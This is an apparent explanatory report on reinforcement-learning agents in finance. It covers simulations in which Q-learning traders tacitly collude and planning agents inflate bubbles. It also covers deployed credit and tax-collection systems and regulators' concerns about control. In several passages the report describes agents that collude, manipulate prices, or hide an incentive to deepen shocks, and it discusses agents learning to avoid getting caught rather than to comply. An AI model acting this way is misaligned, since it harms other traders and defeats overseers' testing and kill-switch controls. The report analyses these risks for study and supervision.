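All these agents are versions of the same simple algorithm, and in most of the experiments they have identical settings. Dou and colleagues say that similarity helps but is not necessary, and they tested agents with different learning rates. With little noise, Δ stayed between about 0.3 and 0.8 for every combination. These were the results with much noise:

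| Learning rates | Δ for each agent |
|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Both 0.001 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| One of each | 1.2 for the agent with 0.001, 0.1 for the other |

A firm gains from the lower learning rate whatever its rival uses, although both firms earn less if both adopt it. Dou and colleagues think a firm is unlikely to upgrade, because its rivals would follow and all their profits would fall. They also found that agents allowed to choose their own learning rates settled on high ones. But real firms choose these settings themselves, and one that quietly installed a better agent could profit until the others caught up. Collusion through over-pruning therefore looks fragile when firms compete to build better software. Price-trigger collusion doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the agents learning well.

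Feedback also affects whether agents coordinate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) studies algorithms that bid in auctions and proves that the statistical link between them disappears if the auction's designer gives them enough feedback. A trading desk might achieve something similar by estimating after each trade what every other order size would have earned. An agent that stopped placing large orders after one bad loss would then still get new estimates of what they would earn.

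The effect of the number of agents is less certain. With little noise, collusion weakened once there were more than about four agents. With much noise, the paper reports that Δ rose with the number of agents and says this agrees with its theory, but the relevant proposition predicts that Δ should fall.

### Agents that plan ahead

The Q-learning agents described so far only react to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, adds a planning module that lets agents anticipate how their trades will affect later conditions. It also adds investors who follow trends.

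When an asset's value rose, the planning agents bought together and pushed the price above the new value. Trend-followers bought as the price climbed. The planning agents then sold to them, and the price fell back to the asset's new value. These agents have to coordinate both their buying and their selling, unlike the agents in the previous section, which manipulated prices alone.

That is harder than holding back. Suppose two agents each own 100 shares that cost 11 and are worth 12, and they have pushed the price to 15. If they sell gradually together at an average of 13.50, each makes 250. If one sells everything first at 14.50, it makes 350 and leaves the other to sell at 12.50 for a gain of 150. A larger bubble makes selling early more tempting. Punishment is also weak if an agent deviates before a bubble has formed, because there is little profit to take away. The agents overcame both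 obstacles when trend-following was strong, using a more complicated set of price triggers.

Goldstein suggests that regulators may worry more about this behaviour than about overcautious trading, because it makes prices volatile as well as less informative. The researchers gave the agents the ability to plan and put exploitable investors in the market, so the result shows that planning agents can find this strategy in a suitable market, but not how common such markets are.

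### Is it really collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". Brown argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, yet the Wharton paper's abstract describes behavior without "agreement, communication, or intent".

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Agents collude if together they earn more than competitive traders would, and if each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. The competitive benchmark already allows for the fact that informed traders hold back in any market to limit their price impact, so this normal caution alone doesn't explain the extra profit.

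The behavioural definition works well for price triggers. Agents using them give up an immediate gain because deviating would bring retaliation, as in a human cartel. The definition works less well for over-pruning, because an agent alone in the market could make the same error and would lose money by trading less than a monopolist should. When two agents make the error separately, it happens to raise both firms' profits. Brown's objection is therefore much stronger for noisy markets.

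The two mechanisms also need different remedies. Over-pruning is an ordinary estimation error, and each firm has its own reason to correct it. Agents that use price triggers are correctly pursuing the profit they are rewarded for, given how their rivals behave, so someone other than the firm has to object, as with the manipulating agent. Goldstein argues that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent, since algorithms can reach the same outcome without either.

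### Learning market makers and nervous investors

In Dou and colleagues' market, the informed traders have market power and the market maker doesn't. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied the reverse case, in which a few market makers set prices by Q-learning. According to Yang (2025), who discussed Dou and colleagues' paper at a workshop, these market makers don't undercut each other, so customers pay more to trade than they would if the market makers competed.

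Yang sees this as further evidence that Q-learning agents favour safe choices over ones with higher but more variable rewards. In Yang's own study of speculators who can attack a currency, Q-learning agents attacked less often, which avoided crises.

The same caution can also cause a crisis. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early. Withdrawing pays 1 for certain, but each withdrawal forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, so those who stay receive less. In one version, the fund doubles its remaining money with probability θ and otherwise pays nothing.

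If θ is 0.8, staying is worth 1.60 on average when everyone stays and 1.05 when the other 29 investors withdraw, so an investor who cares only about the average payoff should stay whatever the others do. But Q-learning investors withdrew too often when the fund could default, even when its prospects were strong. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which someone burned once avoids the stove for good. At their learning rate of 0.1, five defaults in a row would cut an estimate of 1.60 to 0.94, which is less than the certain payoff of 1 from withdrawing.

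Anand and colleagues compare this with over-pruning. In both cases agents give up on a risky action after bad luck, which raises their joint profit in trading but lowers it in the fund. Whether the bias helps the agents or anyone else therefore depends on what the safe action is, and the bias itself is not a tendency to collude.

They also ran the fund experiment with a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which reasoned from a description of the rules instead of learning by trial. The risk of default barely affected its choices. But when the best choice depended on what others did, copies of the model given the same instructions failed to coordinate. They formed different beliefs about the other investors, so some withdrew and others stayed, whereas the Q-learning investors nearly always acted together.

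### From simulated markets to real ones

People may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, which limits what experiments on them can show. Goldstein argues that this concern about external validity is unlikely to arise with AI agents because "they do not know the difference between the two". On this view, the simulations are quite credible guides to real markets.

The argument is right that a Q-learning agent won't behave better because researchers are watching. But external validity also requires the simulated agents and markets to resemble real ones, and the results of these experiments depended heavily on how the agents were designed. Removing one number from the agents' state eliminated price-trigger collusion. A lower learning rate cut Δ in noisy markets from 0.8 to 0.2. A planning module led agents to create bubbles, and replacing Q-learning with a language model changed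 how investors in the same fund behaved.

Which of these results applies depends on which algorithms trading firms use. Goldstein acknowledges that no available data show which market participants rely on which algorithms, so the claim about external validity goes too far. Dou and colleagues more modestly describe their study as "qualitative" and a "proof-of-concept demonstration", and note that trading algorithms in use may not rely only on Q-learning.

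Some of the paper's checks suggest that the results are not specific to one set-up. Price-trigger collusion became more profitable when agents had more information about the past, and the main results held when the market maker also used Q-learning. The paper also cites work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in practice. However, each petrol station sets its own price, whereas a trader sees a single market price that reflects everyone's orders.

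Yang asks whether firms would train agents for as long as the simulations required, whether they would have enough data, and whether market conditions would stay the same in the meantime. The simulated agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second during US trading hours, this would take about 3 to 8,500 years. At a thousand periods per second, it would take from less than a day to 8.5 years, but the market would still have to stay unchanged throughout.

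A firm could avoid the wait by training its agent in a simulator, but the agent would then learn alongside simulated rivals rather than those it will face in the market. Dou and colleagues' agents learned together from the start, so each had adapted to its particular rival. Pairing agents from separate training runs would show whether they still coordinate with rivals they did not train with.

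## Systems in use and the limits placed on them

The colluding agents traded only in simulations. Two much older systems, one for a bank and one for a tax office, handled real money under limits that were not part of the reward.

### Bank One's card limits and interest rates

In 2003, Trench and colleagues described a system that reviewed credit cards at regular intervals and chose when to raise a customer's limit or cut the interest rate. According to *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, they reported that Bank One, a US bank, had adopted it. They estimated that it raised annual profit by about 5%, or $75 million.

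Unlike a Q-learning agent, this system needed a model of its customers. The builders first estimated P(s′ | s, a), the chance that a customer in state s moves to state s′ after action a. They then found the value V of each state by repeating

V(s) ← max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

until the values settled. This is called value iteration. Q-learning learns from one observed step at a time, while value iteration averages over every possible next state, so its answer is only as good as the estimates of P.

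Suppose an account with a low limit earns 10 a quarter and has a 1% chance of a default that costs 300. With a high limit, it earns 16 but has a 2% chance of a default that costs 400. The expected profit per quarter is 7 with the low limit and 8 with the high one. With a quarterly discount factor of 0.97, though, the account is worth 176 with the low limit and 162 with the high one, because default closes the account and ends the income. A system that accounts for future income would keep the low limit. But if staff had raised limits only for safe customers, the system might estimate from the records that the chance of default is 1% with either limit. It would then value the account at 302 with the high limit and recommend the increase.

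Trench and colleagues had to divide customers into coarse groups to make the calculation manageable. Describing a customer by five facts, each with ten levels, gives 100,000 states, and ten possible actions bring the total to a million combinations of state and action to estimate. Using three levels instead reduces the total to 2,430, but customers who differ in important ways get the same treatment.

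They also allowed the system only to raise credit limits and cut interest rates, so customers would usually welcome its decisions. That probably reduced complaints, but it didn't prevent harm, since people tend to borrow more after their limit is raised. As in the Advanzia simulation, the system couldn't reverse an increase that turned out badly.

### New York's tax debts

Abe and colleagues (2010) built a system to manage debt collection for the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance and expected it to save $100 million over three years. Khraishi and Okhrati describe the system as a constrained form of offline Q-learning.

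Constrained reinforcement learning suits this kind of work because a tax office has limits that don't depend on how much money an action brings in. The law forbids some actions, and staff have only so many hours. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a limit, but a constrained agent treats the limit as a separate condition. In the general form, it looks for the policy that

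maximises E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ Cᵢ for every limit i

Here r could be the money collected, cᵢ the amount of resource i that an action uses, such as staff hours, and Cᵢ the total available.

These limits apply to averages, which is not always strict enough. An average of 40 hours a week allows 80 hours one week and none the next. An average limit on unlawful actions would still allow some. For legal rules, it is safer to give the agent a list A(s) of the actions allowed in each state. The Q-learning update then becomes

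Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Restricting the "max" in the update to lawful actions matters as much as blocking unlawful ones. Suppose the agent can phone a taxpayer now, which is worth 2,000, or send a letter and act next month. Next month's best lawful action is worth 1,000, but seizing wages without the required notice would bring in 5,000. With a γ of 0.99, the letter is worth 990. If the max includes the unlawful seizure, the update values the letter at 4,950, and the agent would send letters instead of phoning, even if other software always stops the seizure.

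### A limit compared with a penalty

For staff hours, the choice between a limit and a penalty is less obvious. Suppose an office has 100 overdue cases a month, 30 of them large, and staff have 40 hours for visits. Each visit takes an hour and brings in 300 more than a letter would from a large case, or 120 more from a small one.

With a hard limit, the agent visits all 30 large cases and ten small ones, for a gain of 10,200. If each hour instead carries a penalty of λ, it visits every case that would bring in more than λ. The table shows how many hours of visits the agent would order, including in a month with 60 large cases.

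| Rule | 30 large cases | 60 large cases |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 40 hours | 40 | 40 |
| Penalty of 100 an hour | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty of 150 an hour | 30 | 60 |

A penalty of 100 is too low in both months. With a penalty of 150, the agent wastes ten hours in the first month and orders 20 too many in the second. At exactly 120, the agent's reward is the same whether or not it visits small cases in the first month, so it could order anything from 30 to 100 hours.

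One way to train a constrained agent is to adjust the penalty automatically:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (hours used − 40))

where η sets the size of each adjustment. Starting from 100 with η = 1, the penalty jumps to 160, then falls by 10 a round until it reaches 120. The agent can then meet the limit by visiting every large case and a random one in seven of the small ones. The final λ is also useful to managers, because it shows that another hour of staff time would bring in 120. In the month with 60 large cases the figure would be 300, so a penalty that suited the first month would be far too low.

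A constraint can't correct a bad reward. If past visits went mostly to people who were about to pay anyway, the agent may overestimate the effect of a visit and use its 40 hours on the wrong people, while staying within the law and its budget.

### Expected gains and measured gains

The figures for Bank One and New York are the builders' own estimates, and the New York figure was a forecast. They are also more than 15 years old, so they are not evidence of what either organisation uses today.

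A gain of 5% is hard to separate from everything else that affects a bank's profit. The $75 million implies annual profit of about $1.5 billion without the system, and a change in the economy could easily move that by more than 5%. The best check is to keep a random group of customers on the old policy. If annual profit per customer averages 100 with a standard deviation of 500, and the true gain is 5, a control group of 50,000 would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 9.4. A group of 500,000 would narrow it to between 3.6 and 6.4. (Both figures assume that a much larger group gets the new policy.)

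The live tests at Didi described earlier are better evidence of a benefit, but they tested a model of cause and effect, not a reinforcement learning agent.

### How widely firms use them

Surveys show rapid adoption of AI in finance but contain little about reinforcement learning. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, have surveyed firms together since 2019. The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It was 86% in October 2026, though few firms let AI trade by itself, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

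The latest survey also asked what firms allow AI agents to do. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives these results:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several kinds of agent. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article. The 2% is therefore about two firms. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be as high as 7%.

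"Agent" also has a different meaning in these surveys, covering any AI system that can carry out a series of actions, including one built on a language model. The model's developer may have used reinforcement learning to make its answers more helpful, but that is different from training it on a bank's loans or trading profits. The survey's 80% is therefore not an estimate of how many firms use the kind of agent that Trench or Abe built.

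Evidence on how widely trading firms use reinforcement learning is mixed. A survey of proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money) by the Dutch regulator AFM found that most of their machine learning was supervised and used simple statistical models. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, cited the survey in 2024. In May 2026, by contrast, the ECB described reinforcement learning systems as "commonly used in algorithmic trading". Use may have grown since the survey, but the ECB made its remark only in passing.

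JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI choose trades, according to 凤凰网, and fewer than one in ten surveyed firms expected to have AI agents execute trades within a year. Traders, who have an obvious interest in not being replaced, think such agents are a long way off, partly because an agent might go rogue, as St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*.

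A ban on AI choosing trades still allows reinforcement learning in execution. An execution agent, such as Royal Bank of Canada's, only works out how to carry out a trade that someone else has chosen. It can still affect prices, so having people choose the trades doesn't remove every risk of manipulation.

### What a lack of known cases would show

*Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability*, an April 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the market risks the Bank is testing have not yet caused any harm. This is weak evidence that deployed agents behave well, because software generated the summary and outsiders can't see which firms use which algorithms. An exchange's records include an agent's orders but not the reward that led the agent to place them.

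Suppose ten firms have agents that manipulate prices, and each firm has a 5% chance per year of becoming a public case. The chance of seeing no public case would be 60% over one year and 8% over five, so five years without a case would be fairly reassuring. But if each firm's annual chance of exposure were only 0.5%, the chance of five years without a case would be 78%.

Some failures would be even harder to notice in lending, because a lender records no loss when it wrongly refuses a good borrower or keeps a customer in profitable debt.

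The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, refers to recent incidents that illustrate how difficult it is to align and control the most advanced AI systems, both as single agents and in groups. It does not make this point about reinforcement learning in lending or trading.

### Hall's two imaginary traders

Supervisors have mostly been concerned with what trading agents might do in future. In his speech *Monsters in the deep*, Hall (2024) stressed that he was not seeing these risks in the market. He described two imaginary neural networks. One, "Val", looks for assets whose price differs from their true value. The other, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do.

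With Val, Hall worries that firms might all end up using much the same agent. Money would move to the best-performing design, leaving little incentive to fund alternatives. If one agent then couldn't handle a shock, the others couldn't either. He acknowledges that this is not certain, because agents that used different data and planned over different periods might be as varied as today's human traders.

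If Flo makes its largest profits in unstable markets, its reward encourages it to make shocks worse. Suppose it earns 1 on a normal day but can earn 20 on a day with a shock by selling heavily and deepening the fall. If shocks come on 2% of days, selling this way adds an average of 0.38 a day. A 60-day trial has a 30% chance of containing no shock, in which case Flo would look like a harmless agent. Hall therefore wants firms to build stress tests that search for hidden incentives, and to keep testing after deployment because the agent may change.

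Human feedback could help correct the reward. Evaluators would repeatedly choose the better of two actions, and training would adjust the agent to match their choices. Hall points out that the resulting reward function is unknown. That makes it harder to compare the agent's behaviour with the best policy for its reward.

He also suggests training trading agents to follow the regulator's rule book, much as the AI company Anthropic trains language models on a written "constitution". Each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own model and keep reinforcing them so the agent didn't forget them. Firms would also need to check that the agent had learned to value compliance and not just to avoid getting caught. As with disguised spoofing, a test that uses the same detector as training can't distinguish the two.

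### Limits that work for one firm but not for the market

Hall also recommends limits outside the reward, including tight loss limits and a kill switch that lets people stop the agent. He would hold managers responsible for whatever the agent does, including problems that arise because the firm chose a complex model over a simpler one. One cautious approach is to find trading signals with deep learning but act on them through simpler, more predictable software, which Hall understood firms were already doing.

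But loss limits can make a market-wide fall worse. Suppose ten agents hold the same share, and each must sell everything if the price drops to a set level. Their levels are 95, 94, 93 and so on down to 86, and each sale lowers the price by 1. Bad news takes the price from 100 to 95. The first agent sells, which triggers the second, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is 85. Each limit works as its firm intended, but together they triple the fall, from 5 to 15. Hall cites flash crashes, in which high-frequency traders set off waves of selling, as a worrying precedent.

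Only a limit on the whole market can interrupt this. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). In the example, a halt at 92 would stop the selling after three agents. The pause would give other buyers time to arrive, but the fall could resume if none did.

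Breeden doubts that people can approve everything an agent does. A person who checks one decision a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, while a market maker that updates its prices once a second makes 23,400 updates during US trading hours. People can set limits on an agent like that and watch for unusual behaviour, but they can't check each action in advance.

### Public aims in a private reward

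Breeden also asks whether agents' objective functions could include the aims of public policy. A simple version would be

reward = own profit − κ × harm to others

where κ sets how much weight the harm gets. In Byrd's spoofing simulation, the agent gained so little compared with what the misled traders lost that a κ of just 1% would have turned its profit into a loss.

The harm is hard to measure in practice because a firm sees only its own losses, whereas a simulator records every trader's. An exchange or regulator has more information, but it would still have to separate the losses an agent caused from those that would have happened anyway. A firm that was alone in adopting such a reward could also lose business to its rivals, so the approach would probably require a rule for all firms.

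In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) is more pessimistic about changing objectives. He argues that people can't fully specify an AI agent's objectives in human terms or verify them from outside, so misalignment may be undetectable. He recommends separate markets that preserve a human fallback. His argument applies best to a regulator examining someone else's agent. A firm can at least read the reward it wrote and test the agent in conditions it chooses, though neither proves that the agent will behave well in new conditions.

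### The Bank of England's tests

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the second is about what agents could do. Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

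The same parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden disagreed in a letter published in April 2026 and said that the Bank was running simulations, with a focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). One of these, Project Logos, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank is working on it with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks.

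Project Logos uses language models as its agents, which makes sense given how firms now use AI, but the results may not apply to agents that learn from trading profit. The two kinds of agent behaved very differently in the European Central Bank's simulated fund, so a market could appear safe from herding in a test with one kind but not in a test with the other. Herding is also a separate problem from collusion. Agents can all sell at once because they have the same information, even if each has a sensible reward and none has learned to respond to its rivals.

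### Rules on models and testing

UK supervisors mostly apply their existing rules to AI. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* points to the Bank's 2023 principles for banks on model risk, which is the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or that people misuse. Banks and insurers that met with the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's supervisory arm, saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, though they also know best where the current ones are hard to follow.

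Separate meetings with chief risk officers covered four parts of the principles: risk appetite, explainability, data quality and ongoing monitoring. All four apply to a reinforcement learning agent. Risk appetite should determine how heavily large losses count in the reward. Data quality checks should cover why past staff made the decisions in the records. Monitoring has to allow for delayed outcomes. If loans take two years to default, a lender that reviews its agent every quarter will review it eight times before seeing the full results of the first quarter's lending.

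Other guidance is more general. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, covering management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026), the FCA set out what it expects of firms and technology providers that develop AI agents for financial services.

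A firm can follow such guidance only if it knows what its agent was trained to do, and many firms depend on outside suppliers. In the October survey, 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important came from third parties. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, 凤凰网 reports. These figures cover all kinds of AI, but the problem is particularly serious for an agent that learns from a reward. For example, a lender that buys a collections agent without seeing its reward can't tell whether the reward counts a payment holiday as a success.
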